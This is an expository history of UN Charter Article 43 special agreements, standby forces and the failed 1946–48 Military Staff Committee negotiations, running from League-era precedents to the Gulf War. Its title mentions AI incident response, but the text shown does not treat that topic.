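# Pre-committed capacity for international emergencies: UN special agreements, standby forces and AI incident response

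## What the UN Charter promised in 1945

Pre-committed capacity means people, equipment, stocks, money or computing power promised before an emergency for use when it comes. The best-known such promise is Article 43 of the United Nations Charter, which delegates from fifty governments drew up at San Francisco in 1945. Article 43 commits every member state to make armed forces available when called on by the Security Council, the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. A treaty between the Council and the state, called a special agreement, would set the details, but no state has ever concluded one. *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024) recounts how the Council's permanent members disagreed over the terms early in the Cold War. The Council has since relied on whatever forces states volunteer for each operation. Governments have tried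 the same idea with oil stocks, disaster teams and pandemic money, and some people now propose it for emergencies caused by AI systems.

Emergency help that governments assemble after a crisis begins tends to arrive late, because somebody has to ask each contributor, wait for an answer, and then settle transport, money and command. Governments that promise help beforehand may still refuse when they look at the actual crisis. In 1994 nineteen governments had made standby commitments to the UN, but none agreed to join the enlarged mission in Rwanda, according to *United Nations Peace Operations and Prospects for a Standby Force* (1995) by Scheffer, then an adviser to the American ambassador at the UN.

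### Degrees of commitment

Promises differ in how tightly they bind, and the practical test is who still has a decision to make once the emergency has come.

| Form | What exists beforehand | Who decides whether the capacity goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc coalition | No commitment; states assemble for one operation | Each state, each time |
| Standby arrangement | A list of units that a state might provide | Each state, each time |
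| Call-on right | A binding right over capacity that its owner uses for other work until the call | The body that holds the right |
| Standing force | A force already assembled under common command | The body that controls the force |

Planners can use a standby list to learn what capacity exists and how fast it could move, but each government still decides whether to provide it. UN officials in the 1990s described their own list as a set of "conditional offers", in a briefing that Scheffer quotes.

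Article 43 describes a call-on right, under which soldiers stay in their national army until the Security Council calls for them. That call is the trigger, the decision that turns the promise of soldiers into a duty to provide them. For the right to be of much use, the parties must also agree on readiness, meaning how soon the capacity can start work and in what condition. They may add a recall clause, which lets a contributor take its capacity back for its own emergency.

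A standing force is faster still, since nobody has to contribute anything new, but it also takes the most control away from governments. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China examined the idea in detail in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington mansion where they drafted the plan for the UN. Scheffer reports that they rejected a permanent force and chose an on-call one.

### What the League lacked

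The Charter's drafters could learn from the recent failure of the League of Nations. The League, which began work in 1920, had no forces and no right to require members to provide them. If a member went to war in breach of the League's Covenant, Article 16 required the League Council to recommend what military, naval or air force each of the other members should contribute, but governments could decline.

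France had wanted something firmer, and a committee under the former prime minister Léon Bourgeois proposed an international force or, failing that, national contingents at the League's service, with a permanent international staff to organise training and check members' armaments. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes how British and American opposition defeated the plan. President Wilson argued that the American public would not accept foreign inspection of the country's military. France tried again at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, proposing to reserve major weapons for use under a League mandate and to give the League Council a police force. By then this would have required rewriting the Covenant, which the major powers would not consider.

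The weakness was known at the time. A League-era text in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* reports a general view that the Covenant's guarantees were too indefinite and too uncertain in application to give adequate security, and that the Council's unanimity rule weakened them further. In October 1935 the members of the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant by invading Ethiopia. Sanctions followed, but Italy still occupied the country, and the sanctions ended on 15 July 1936, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. Even if troops had been available, the League's members would have had to agree to use them, and they might well have failed to agree to use them against Italy.

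The League did deploy troops successfully once. In December 1934, some 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch troops went to the Saar, a German territory under League administration, to keep order during a plebiscite. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that the troops never had to use their weapons. No state had committed them in advance. But the force had a limited task and no army to fight, so it is weak evidence of what an improvised force could do against an aggressor.

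Levin quotes a June 1947 statement to the Security Council that the founders had decided against repeating the experience of the League, which had "relied solely upon the individual action of Member States" for its sanctions and so depended on each government's separate choice.

### Why Article 45 names air forces

One service gets an article of its own. Under Article 45 members must hold national air-force contingents "immediately available" for combined enforcement action.

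The idea was older than the UN. Between the wars, many people in Britain believed that air power was, or soon would be, the ultimate force in international affairs. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) shows how liberal internationalists combined that belief with their hopes for new institutions. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes proposals for states to surrender their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, keep only light aircraft, and let a League air force police disarmament. The campaign revived during the Second World War. According to *Air Power for a United Nations* (Zaidi, 2021), its American backers included supporters of international law and a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the swollen aviation industry. In Britain it appealed to people who pictured the British and Americans policing the world together.

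The Soviet Union pressed for an international air force at Dumbarton Oaks, arguing that it would allow faster action. *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State* records a private talk between Stettinius, the American under secretary, and the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko wanted each of the four powers to place aircraft at the Council's disposal, for use "without the delay of many days" that a government's authorization would cause. Stettinius asked whether he meant a new uniform and special insignia. Gromyko said he did not. He agreed that British, Soviet and American planes would operate together under one Allied command, and added that his government thought of troops and ships in the same way. Stettinius said the Americans would have to study use at a moment's notice further, because their Constitution gave the Senate a part in it.

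The American counter-proposal kept the forces national. Each state would maintain a set quota of air, sea and land forces, ready to move as soon as the Council ordered it, and a warning order would state when they came under the Council's command. The British accepted the proposal. According to Stettinius, in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*, the Soviet side asked whether it ruled out an air corps under the Council's direct control and requested a few days to think. Ten days of meetings later, the question was still open. A newspaper report of 21 September 1944, in the Papers Past archive, put the surrender of American units to an international commander's command first among the American objections.

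Article 45 reads like a compromise between the two positions. The contingents stay national, as the Americans wanted, but states must keep them at hand and the Council plans their joint use. At San Francisco, Australia objected that under the article only air forces would be immediately available. The British delegate replied that the wording merely stressed the special position of air power as a weapon ready at once, and the Americans pointed out that special agreements could provide for other rapid forces. Levin writes that Australia withdrew its objection on condition that the committee's final report include both readings.

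### Article 43, clause by clause

The first paragraph sets out the general duty. All members "undertake to make available to the Security Council, on its call" armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage. A country with a small army could therefore contribute a port or an air corridor. But the same sentence makes delivery depend on "a special agreement or agreements", so a state that joins the UN agrees to provide forces in principle but does not commit any specific units until it concludes such an agreement.

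The second paragraph lists what an agreement must cover: the numbers and types of forces, their degree of readiness, their general location, and the nature of the facilities and assistance. This specifies military capacity quite well but leaves gaps as a contract. The Article sets no rule for how much each state should give, which became the main quarrel once negotiations began. It also doesn't cover who pays, how long a commitment lasts, or whether a contributor under attack may recall its troops. Levin interprets these gaps as leaving the parties free to set their own terms, including an opt-out for deployments that a contributor finds objectionable. An opt-out might make agreements easier to sign, but a wide enough one would turn the call-on right back into a standby arrangement.

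The third paragraph sets out the procedure. The Council is to initiate negotiations "as soon as possible", and it may reach agreements with individual members or with groups of members. Each signatory state must then ratify its agreement through its own constitutional process. Under the Dumbarton Oaks draft, the Council only had to approve the agreements, but the Charter as adopted made it a party to them and responsible for starting the talks.

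Because of that change, the duty to begin negotiations lies with the Council, which is an organ of the UN and not a party to the Charter. Levin concludes that arguably no member state has broken Article 43 by failing to carry it out. He also records the counterargument that the states on the Council are parties, and could be held responsible for what they prevent it from doing. Even on that view, "as soon as possible" sets no deadline after which a state would be in default.

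### From declaring a threat to commanding the troops

If the agreements had existed, the Council would first have determined under Article 39 that there was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications. Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces if it considers those measures inadequate or they have proved so. It would then have called on forces under the special agreements. Article 48 lets it decide whether all members or only some must act.

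Each of these decisions needed seven votes out of eleven in 1945 (nine out of fifteen since 1965), including those of all five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. Gromyko had insisted at Dumbarton Oaks that the great powers must be unanimous even in their own disputes. Stettinius warned him that the American public would find it hard to accept a state voting on its own case. The Soviet position prevailed on enforcement, so the promised forces were never a realistic remedy against the five states with the most military power.

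States without a seat on the Council got a smaller concession. Before the Council calls on such a state for armed forces, Article 44 requires it to invite that state to take part in decisions about using its contingents. Levin thinks this includes a vote, because the Charter adds the words "without vote" where it gives outsiders only a right to be heard. It is less clear whether nine votes would still suffice with extra states voting, or whether the contributor could vote on the underlying decision to use force. In any case the contributor would have no veto, so the Council could send its soldiers to a war it had voted against, unless its special agreement provided otherwise. The invitation covers only armed forces, so a state that had promised a harbour or a right of passage would not be invited.

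Under Articles 46 and 47, the Military Staff Committee helps the Council plan the use of force and is responsible for the "strategic direction" of the troops. The committee consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The question of who would command the troops in the field was too hard to settle in 1945, so the Charter leaves it for the members to work out "subsequently".

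Two further articles cover situations in which the Council has not acted or cannot yet act. Article 51 preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. It grew out of American concern over regional defence pacts, and an early draft in the U.S. State Department's records opens with the case in which the Council "fails to prevent aggression". States could therefore keep making alliances in case the new system failed.

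Article 106 applies until the Council judges that enough special agreements are in force for it to begin using its powers under Article 42. Until then, the five permanent members are to consult one another, and other members as needed, about joint action on the organization's behalf. Stettinius reported on the eighteenth day of the Dumbarton Oaks talks that the negotiators had tentatively agreed on something stronger than consultation: the four powers, and other states in a position to do so, should provide the necessary forces until the agreements existed. Article 106 has no expiry date, so the temporary arrangement lasts as long as the agreements are missing.

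The Council can still use force without special agreements. Levin follows the common view that Articles 42 and 48 allow it to authorise a coalition of willing states, and it has done so repeatedly. But it has no agreed body of troops that it can call up when their government is unwilling to send them.

### Congress and the Participation Act

The difficulty Stettinius had raised was publicly discussed in the United States before the Charter existed. The Manawatu Times' *Agreement on Principle At Dumbarton Oaks* (1944) noted that nobody had settled whether the American delegate would have to return to Washington for approval before every vote to use force. If he did, American forces could never be immediately available.

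Congress provided for special agreements in the UN Participation Act of 20 December 1945. Section 6, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, authorises the president to negotiate a special agreement with the Security Council, subject to approval by an Act or joint resolution of Congress. Approval requires a majority in both houses, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Once Congress has approved the agreement, the president needs no further authorisation to provide the listed forces when the Council calls for them under Article 42. The section does not authorise the president to provide anything not listed in the agreement.

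So Congress would decide when the agreement was signed, and the president would not have to wait for a vote during a crisis. In exchange, the agreement would limit how many troops the president could use. Scheffer, who studied the debates, gives the example of a hypothetical agreement for 20,000 soldiers. The president could use them in UN "police actions" without asking Congress again, but would need its approval to use any more. Members of Congress had limited international policing in mind, and they meant to keep their constitutional power to declare war if a real one arose.

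The president has never had an agreement to submit. In 1949 Congress added a more limited power for UN work outside Chapter VII, the Charter's enforcement chapter. The president may lend the UN up to 1,000 military personnel at a time as observers, guards or other non-combatants if he finds, after the UN asks, that doing so is consistent with the national interest.

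## The negotiations of 1946 to 1948 and why they failed

Under Article 43, the Security Council was responsible for opening negotiations. On 16 February 1946, a month after its first meeting, the Council told the Military Staff Committee that its first task was to study Article 43 from the military point of view. The committee's officers had begun meeting less than two weeks before. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of practice under the article, lists no other attempt to draw up a plan for carrying it out.

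After a year, the committee had still not reported. In December 1946 the General Assembly urged the Council to hurry, and on 13 February 1947 the Council gave the committee until 30 April to recommend at least the basic principles for a UN armed force. The committee met the deadline with 41 draft articles, but its members had agreed on only 25. For the other 16 they submitted rival texts, and each delegation gave its reasons, many of which appear in *The Security Council*, a chapter of the UN yearbook. The Council planned to settle these principles first, then the total size of the force, and then the special agreements with individual states, but it never finished the principles.

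### What the officers agreed on

The 25 agreed articles provided for a force of borrowed national units. Each member would offer the best trained and equipped of the formations it normally kept. The five permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and other states would contribute later. A state could still provide facilities instead of troops, and nobody could press it to enlarge its army for the purpose. Each state would keep its own contingent supplied with replacements, transport and ammunition, which partly answered the question of cost that the Charter had left open.

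The officers made less progress on readiness. The Council would set the required readiness for each state during the negotiations, and each agreement would set a time limit for preparing any unit that the government did not keep ready for combat. The draft articles do not specify a number of days.

The officers did find a formula for command, a question the delegates at San Francisco had put off. Troops would stay under the exclusive command of their own government until the Council called on them, and would then come under the Council's control. But each contingent would keep its national commander and its national discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his own government on all matters. A government that disliked how the operation was going would therefore hear about it quickly, and could presumably send its commander instructions in reply.

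### Six weeks in the Council

The Council's debate opened on 4 June 1947 with a small sign of mistrust. The American government had asked in a letter for the subject to go on the agenda, which listed the letter separately from the committee's report. Gromyko, by now the Soviet representative on the Council, asked what the letter was for. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 43, 138th meeting* (1947), the American deputy representative, Herschel Johnson, assured him there was no hidden purpose.

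The next stage of the talks concerned the total size of the force, which draft articles 7 and 8 covered. The Soviet delegation had accepted these articles only on condition that the others accept its version of draft article 11, on how much each permanent member should contribute. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain did not think this condition had to stop all the work, but he warned on 10 June 1947 that somebody might argue that it did, and he asked the Security Council to take up article 11 very soon. He also supported a Belgian proposal to send the whole report to a committee of all eleven Council members. Faris el-Khouri of Syria thought that pointless, since the same states would be no more likely to agree in a committee. Both speeches are in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 45, 140th meeting* (1947).

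The Council decided to begin with the 25 articles that were already agreed. Between 18 and 30 June it adopted them all, subject to a decision on the report as a whole. It changed little, and several of its amendments only inserted the Charter's words "on its call".

The Council then reached article 11 and got no further. Its members asked the officers to estimate the force's size, and later to explain the word "initial", but the answers didn't help. The Council adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947 and did not return to it, although the subject stayed on its list of business. It never discussed the other fifteen disputed articles separately.

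### Equal or comparable contributions

China, France, Britain and the United States wanted each permanent member to make a "comparable" overall contribution at the start. The mix of land, sea and air forces could differ widely, so one power might send mostly aircraft and another mostly infantry. The Soviet text required all five to provide forces of equal strength and the same composition, though the Council could allow deviations in individual cases if a permanent member asked for one.

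Gromyko argued the Soviet case on 6 June, in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 44, 139th meeting* (1947). The Charter gives the five permanent members an equal position and an equal responsibility for peace, and he thought none of them should gain an advantage through what it contributed. He argued that if some supplied the planes and others the ships or the soldiers, certain states would dominate and might use the force "in the interests of individual powerful States". He also thought a small force would be enough, because Germany and Japan were beaten and the General Assembly had just called for a general reduction of armaments. If the force was small, even the weaker permanent members could contribute as much as the others.

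The British delegation replied that the five powers should make equal sacrifices, and that their armed forces were too different to do so by contributing identical units. The French called identical contributions Utopian. The Chinese position is perhaps the most telling, because China was one of the weaker military powers and had a good deal of status to gain from formal equality. Its officers granted that equal shares would be ideal, but said that insisting on them would weaken the force. Muniz, the Brazilian representative, dismissed the Soviet principle as a superficial consideration of prestige.

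More than prestige was at stake. A force that can act anywhere in the world has to travel by air or sea, and in 1947 the Americans and British were far ahead in long-range aircraft and navies. With comparable contributions, they would probably have supplied the planes and ships that determined where the force could go, while the Soviet Union supplied soldiers who depended on them for transport.

Cadogan's speech of 10 June gave Moscow another reason to care. Belgium and Brazil had complained that a permanent member could veto action against itself. Cadogan answered that the other states could then act under Article 51, on self-defence, and jointly use the forces they had already made available to the Council. He meant to reassure small countries, but a Soviet listener could just as well have concluded that the UN force, minus the Soviet contingent, might one day serve as a coalition against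 the Soviet Union. Gromyko had spoken four days before Cadogan, so he wasn't replying to him, but he could have seen the same possibility in the 1945 Charter.

### What equality would have done to the force

The main American objection was that equal contributions would limit the whole force to what the weakest member could supply. If all five powers had to give the same number of every type of unit, the total would be five times the smallest share. If the weakest air force could spare only 60 bombers, the five together would provide 300, however many the Americans owned. The Soviet Union had no aircraft carriers in 1947, so the combined force would have had none either.

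How much this mattered depended on how large a force the Council needed, and the estimates the officers sent on 30 June differed widely. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. 'Police' Force* printed them the same day. They cover the whole UN force, not each country's share, and the officers stressed that the estimates did not commit their governments.

| | United States | Britain, with China agreeing | France |
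|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| All aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| Ground divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

Britain and France also listed escort vessels and minesweepers. The American ground force would have totaled about 280,000 soldiers, assuming about 14,000 in a full division.

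If the five permanent members alone had supplied the air force in the American estimate in equal shares, each, including China, would have had to provide 760 aircraft. Under the British estimate, each would have provided 240, which is still a lot for a country with a weak air force but much closer to what Gromyko had in mind. The argument about equality was therefore largely about the size of the force. Equal shares could have produced a small force without carriers, but nothing like the one in the American estimate.

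The Soviet officers gave no numbers on 30 June 1947 and maintained that the Council had to agree on principles first. They gave way within weeks. Vasiliev (1948), in *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman of the Military Staff*, reported that all delegations had submitted estimates by 31 July. By then the Council had given up on article 11.

Gromyko insisted that his rule was flexible, because a country that found it hard to match the others' air forces could ask the Council for an exception. The Americans replied that an effective force would need so many exceptions that they would become the rule. Each exception also needed a special decision of the Council. If that counted as a question of substance, any permanent member could have vetoed it and kept the carriers out of the force. But the Council also had to approve each special agreement, so the Soviet Union could presumably have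 vetoed any it disliked, and the equality rule may have added less protection than both sides assumed.

### Bases

The American, British and Chinese officers wanted every special agreement to contain a general guarantee of passage and of the use of whatever bases a member had available. The details could be settled at the same time or later. The French preferred a list of named bases in each agreement, with further agreements if an operation needed more. The Soviet text offered "assistance and facilities", including passage, but did not mention bases. The Council and the state would settle the conditions in another agreement "at the appropriate time".

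Article 43 does not mention bases either, and the delegations disagreed about whether it covered them. The Americans considered bases the major part of "facilities", and the British thought that no UN force could act effectively without them. Gromyko said that the Charter would have named bases if it had required them, and that providing them inevitably affected a country's sovereignty. He argued that the Council would be legalising the continuous presence of foreign troops, which the states that sent them could use to put pressure on their hosts. Draft article 27, backed by the other four delegations, addressed part of this objection by letting a host keep sovereignty, control and command over any base it offered. The Soviet delegation rejected that article too, because it did not want bases in the document at all.

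A worldwide guarantee of access would have benefited the United States and Britain much more than the Soviet Union. The Americans and the British had forces and interests on every ocean, while the Soviet army seldom had to operate overseas.

All three versions were incomplete as advance commitments. Under the Soviet text, even a right of passage depended on a new negotiation, probably in the middle of the crisis. The French officers pointed out that having to conclude agreements on bases during an emergency would give the aggressor time. The Americans and British favoured a general guarantee without a list, but planners could not have learned from it which harbours would be in working order, and the French thought a state should know exactly which of its bases to keep prepared.

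### Where the forces would wait, and when they would leave

Between operations, the American, British and Chinese text let each state keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right of access. The Soviet text confined it to the contributor's own territory and waters, except in cases under Article 107 of the Charter, which concerns the enemy states of the Second World War. Troops occupying Germany would therefore have been allowed to stay there. The French proposal would have allowed contingents at home and, abroad, only in former enemy countries, countries that had granted access in a treaty registered with and published by the UN, and certain strategic areas that the Council would specify.

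Distance was probably the main concern here. An American contingent that had to wait in the United States would have to cross an ocean to start any operation outside the Americas, while a Soviet one could reach much of Europe and Asia overland. The other four permanent members also wanted the forces spread out so that the Council could act quickly anywhere in the world, and wanted states to inform the Council of movements that affected the forces' availability. The Soviet Union accepted neither article. Gromyko thought that equal contributions would ensure geographic distribution, because each of the five would have an equal contingent on its territory.

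The dispute over withdrawal was similar. Four delegations wanted troops to return to their agreed locations as soon as possible after an operation, on dates the Council would set. The Soviet text required troops to return to their own countries within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise. Any troops still on the territory of a state that had admitted them would have another 30 days to leave.

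The four reasonably objected that nobody could say in advance how long a withdrawal would take. But the number of days mattered less than what would happen if the Council could not agree. If the Council had to set the date, one permanent member could delay the withdrawal with a veto. Under the Soviet rule, the troops would leave on schedule unless the Council voted to keep them, so any permanent member could make them leave by vetoing an extension. A government that expected to be in the minority had good reason to prefer the Soviet rule. The issue was also current, since one of the first complaints the Council received, in January 1946, was Iran's about interference by Soviet officials and armed forces.

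### Taking troops back

The recall clause divided the five powers in an unusual way. China and France proposed draft article 17, which would have let a state take back the forces it had promised if it needed them for self-defence or in a national emergency. The state would then resume its obligations as soon as possible. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States rejected the proposal.

The French counted floods and fires as emergencies, since the nearest soldiers have to help and there is no time to ask the UN in New York. They also included an attempt by a faction to seize power illegally, arguing that a legitimate government has the same right to defend itself against an attack from within as against one from outside. The Chinese government, which was fighting a civil war, agreed. Its officers said that crushing an illegal revolt early might prevent an international conflict. They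 also argued that a state can keep a smaller army if the same troops can serve both purposes.

Britain answered that nobody could define "national emergency" precisely, and that states would use the term as a loophole. The Americans objected that a government could cancel its agreement without consulting the Council, the other party to it. The Soviet delegation thought that Article 51 covered self-defence well enough, and that the Charter contained nothing about emergencies.

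Yet neither Britain nor the United States expected states to leave their soldiers with the Council while their own country was in danger. The British officers wrote that a state which really had to use its promised forces would have no difficulty in justifying itself. The Americans expected the Council to recognise such cases, including temporary troubles inside a country. But they rejected a written right to take troops back. That left the Council to plan with troops that states might withdraw, and with no rule about who decides, how much notice to give or when the troops must return. The Franco-Chinese clause was too loose on the first two points, but it did require the troops to return.

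The French had coupled their clause with the most demanding offer any delegation made. Except in emergencies, they wanted states to need the Council's approval for any movement likely to change a contingent's location or readiness. They admitted that this meant surrendering some sovereignty and said France would accept it if other governments did the same. China, Britain and the United States supported a text that only required states to notify the Council, and France accepted it too.

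### Ridgway's two divisions

While the officers in New York compared totals, the American government had to decide what it would provide. George Marshall, the secretary of state, wanted reasons that would convince the American delegation to the General Assembly. *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway, 1947) gave the army's reasons. Ridgway, the army's representative on the Military Staff Committee, wrote it as a secret memorandum to General Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, on 19 September.

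The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved a corps of two divisions, between fifty and sixty thousand soldiers. Ridgway described it as the smallest unit that would suit American power and prestige, fight for a long time and bring the hospitals, postal service and recreation that the American public expected for its troops. A corps would also have a senior American general, answerable to Washington and subject only to the operational control of an Allied commander-in-chief. A single division would almost certainly come under a foreign general below the commander-in-chief. If that general were Russian, Ridgway wrote, he might brutally disregard American lives, and public opinion at home might then force the United States to withdraw the division and cause the whole operation to collapse.

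Ridgway advised keeping the UN contingent as small a part of the army as the needs that set its minimum size allowed. Once Congress had approved the corps and the Council had called for it, it could go anywhere in the world, and the United States could not use it elsewhere even if the national interest required that. The army would have to "write it off" from its available strength.

Two divisions are a tenth of the twenty that American officers had proposed for the whole force in June. The two figures may be consistent, since the United States might have made up its share with ships and aircraft, and the estimates were not binding. But if the five permanent members had each sent two divisions, as the equality rule would have required once the Americans offered two, they would have supplied only half of the twenty, although under the agreed articles they were to provide the major part of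 the force at the start.

### The committee's last year

After the Council adjourned, the officers continued without it. Once every delegation had finally submitted its estimate, they set up a subcommittee to discuss informally how to reconcile the figures. The subcommittee reported on 23 December 1947, and the full committee spent the first half of 1948 considering its report.

On 2 July 1948 the chairman, Lieutenant-General Vasiliev of the Soviet army, told the Council that the committee could not carry out its final review of the force's size, or make any more progress towards special agreements, until the Council resolved the disagreements over the principles of April 1947. The Council had already tried to resolve them and failed. The same five governments sat in both bodies, and each had a veto in the Council, so the committee was in effect waiting for its own members to agree.

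### Rivalry or reluctance

Historians have offered two main explanations for the failure. Eric Grove attributed it to the rivalry of the early Cold War, while Jonathan Soffer saw a more general unwillingness among governments to give up control of their forces. Both can be true. If rivalry was the obstacle, though, states on good terms should be able to make such agreements, whereas they will still hold back if the obstacle was reluctance to give up control.

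The voting pattern supports Grove. In eleven of the sixteen disputed articles, the Soviet Union stood alone against the other four. That count overstates the number of separate disagreements, since three of the eleven (on the force's total strength, later changes to it, and additional contributions) repeat the argument about equality. But the talks broke down over an East–West issue, and Cadogan told the Council that the committee's failures were largely due to "underlying political differences".

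The Soviet reversal on air forces supports the same conclusion. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, Gromyko wanted each of the great powers to place aircraft at the Council's disposal for immediate use. In 1947 the Soviet officers opposed any special provision for the air contingents in the general principles and wanted to leave the matter until special agreements existed. The decline in relations with Washington and London explains this change better than a fixed dislike of sharing control does.

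Soffer's explanation fits much of the remaining disagreement, but three disputes split the wartime allies along other lines. The Americans and British sided with the Soviet Union on the recall clause. France joined the Soviet Union in favouring a looser supply exception for states that could not equip their own contingents. France and Britain wanted the Council to be able to appoint a supreme commander with separate land, sea and air chiefs under him, while China, the Soviet Union and the United States would accept only an overall commander or commanders. The American and British estimates of aircraft also differed from each other by a factor of three.

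The clearest evidence of reluctance comes from American documents about the American position. Formally, the Americans held that every state should be free to offer the forces it considered "reasonable and proper", with the Council deciding whether to accept them. Ridgway's memorandum supports both historians. His fear of a Russian general came from Cold War rivalry, but his wish to keep the contingent small would apply to any call that took American troops away from American purposes, whoever sat on the Council. Governments also concluded no special agreements when interest in them revived in the 1990s, after the Cold War. This suggests that rivalry was not the whole explanation, although by then the Council had become used to volunteers and needed the agreements less.

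Rivalry best explains why the talks stopped at article 11 in July 1947, but a compromise on that article probably wouldn't have produced the force that the Charter describes. Negotiators still had to resolve a dozen disputed articles on other subjects, then agree on the force's total size and negotiate separately with every contributor, and each country would have had to ratify its agreement. Meanwhile, the United States, the world's largest economy, was preparing to offer only two divisions.

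## Improvised forces, standby lists and Rwanda, 1950 to 1995

The Security Council had no promised troops to call on when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Two days later it recommended that UN members help the South repel the attack. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so he wasn't there to veto the decision. The United States took command and supplied most of the foreign troops, and fifteen other countries sent combat units. Levin notes that the Council cited no particular article of the Charter.

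An ad hoc coalition could evidently fight a major war in the UN's name, but the circumstances in Korea were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union was absent from the Security Council, and the United States already had an army nearby in occupied Japan.

### Units for the General Assembly

The Soviet delegate returned to the Security Council in August 1950 and could again veto its resolutions. On 3 November the General Assembly responded by adopting the Uniting for Peace resolution. It allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours if a veto keeps the Council from acting, and to recommend collective measures, including armed force against an aggressor.

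The Assembly also tried again to secure pre-committed capacity. It asked every member to keep some units of its national forces trained, organised and equipped for prompt UN service if the Council or the Assembly recommended it. This was much weaker than Article 43, because the Assembly could only recommend these steps and no state had a duty to form the units or send them. Each government would follow its own constitutional process when a crisis came, which was the delay that the American Participation Act had tried to avoid. States could also use the units in their own defence, so the request contained a recall clause of the kind that had divided the officers in 1947. Even on these easy terms, few governments set aside specific units.

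### Eleven days to Suez

In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The British and French vetoed action in the Council, so the dispute went to the Assembly under Uniting for Peace. On 4 November the Assembly gave Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, 48 hours to plan an emergency force. The Assembly set up a command the next day, and the first soldiers landed in Egypt on 15 November. About 6,000 were there by early February 1957. More than twenty governments had offered troops, and Hammarskjöld accepted them from ten.

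These soldiers arrived quickly, even though no state had committed them in advance, partly because contributors could expect little fighting. Egypt had agreed to the force, and the invaders were under heavy American pressure to leave. The commander, the Canadian general E. L. M. Burns, already led the UN's truce observers in the region and could start with officers from that mission. The UN also had more offers of troops than it needed. When Egypt refused a Canadian infantry battalion, the UN could use other countries' infantry, and Canada sent support units.

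Scheffer gives three later examples of fast deployment without a permanent force. Several companies reached the Congo within two days in 1960, 600 soldiers reached the Middle East within 48 hours in 1973, and 307 people reached the border between Iran and Iraq within eleven days in 1988. He attributes the speed to political will and the ability to move quickly. The 1973 deployment was also fast because the first troops came from the UN force in Cyprus, so they were already serving with the UN and were a short flight away.

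All of these were small forces or advance parties. Larger missions in the early 1990s did worse, and Scheffer describes late deployments in Cambodia, Croatia and Somalia. The slowest example is in the US Congressional Research Service's June 1995 study, *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*. In February 1993 the Council added three infantry battalions to its mission on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. One of them was not fully in place until January 1994.

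### Who pays for an improvised force

The UN found troops for Suez more easily than it found the money. The Soviet Union and several other states refused to pay for that force, or for the larger one that the Council sent to the Congo in 1960 to help the new government keep order and get Belgian troops out. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and the Court gave it in July 1962 as *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*.

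Article 17 of the Charter lets the Assembly divide "the expenses of the Organization" among all members. The objecting states argued that the cost of armed forces came under Article 43 instead, which left payment to special agreements that only the Council could conclude. Since no such agreements existed, they said, the Assembly had no right to charge members. They also argued that the Secretary-General had chosen the contributors to the Congo force when that choice belonged to the Council.

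Other governments answered that Article 43 concerned enforcement against a state, whereas the Congo's own government had invited the UN. Hammarskjöld pointed out that nobody had ever suggested special agreements for such a purpose. The objectors replied that if Article 43 did not apply because no agreements existed, then Article 106 did, and the permanent members should be deciding together what to do. The United Nations record of practice summarises the exchange and reprints the Court's answer.

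The Court found, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly could charge the costs to all members. It held that neither force was an enforcement action under Chapter VII, so Article 43 did not apply. The judges added that the objectors would have lost even if it had applied. A state negotiating a special agreement would be entitled to ask the UN to bear part of the cost, and if the Council accepted, that part would be an ordinary expense for the Assembly to divide among members. The Court also doubted that anyone could foresee every cost in an agreement signed long before the event. It refused to accept that the lack of agreements had "left the Security Council impotent in the face of an emergency situation".

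The opinion gave improvisation legal support, which removed a reason to negotiate special agreements. But advisory opinions aren't binding, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. The Court's remark about unforeseeable costs applies to any advance promise of help. The parties can decide beforehand who pays for transport or fuel, but they can only guess how much of either an emergency will require.

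Peacekeeping missions normally have the consent of the parties and do not go on the offensive. Lawyers have never agreed on which article of the Charter authorises them. Hammarskjöld joked that they belonged to "Chapter Six and a Half", between peaceful settlement (Chapter VI) and enforcement (Chapter VII). Levin reports that states still generally accept the UN's power to send them.

### The Gulf War

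Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the five permanent members could agree. This was a good occasion for the Council to use the machinery of 1945. At first, in resolution 665, it asked the states whose warships were enforcing the embargo on Iraq to use the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate". In November, in resolution 678, it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use force. According to the United Nations record for these years, the Council did not mention the committee again. Levin notes that the United States had opposed placing the allied forces under the committee.

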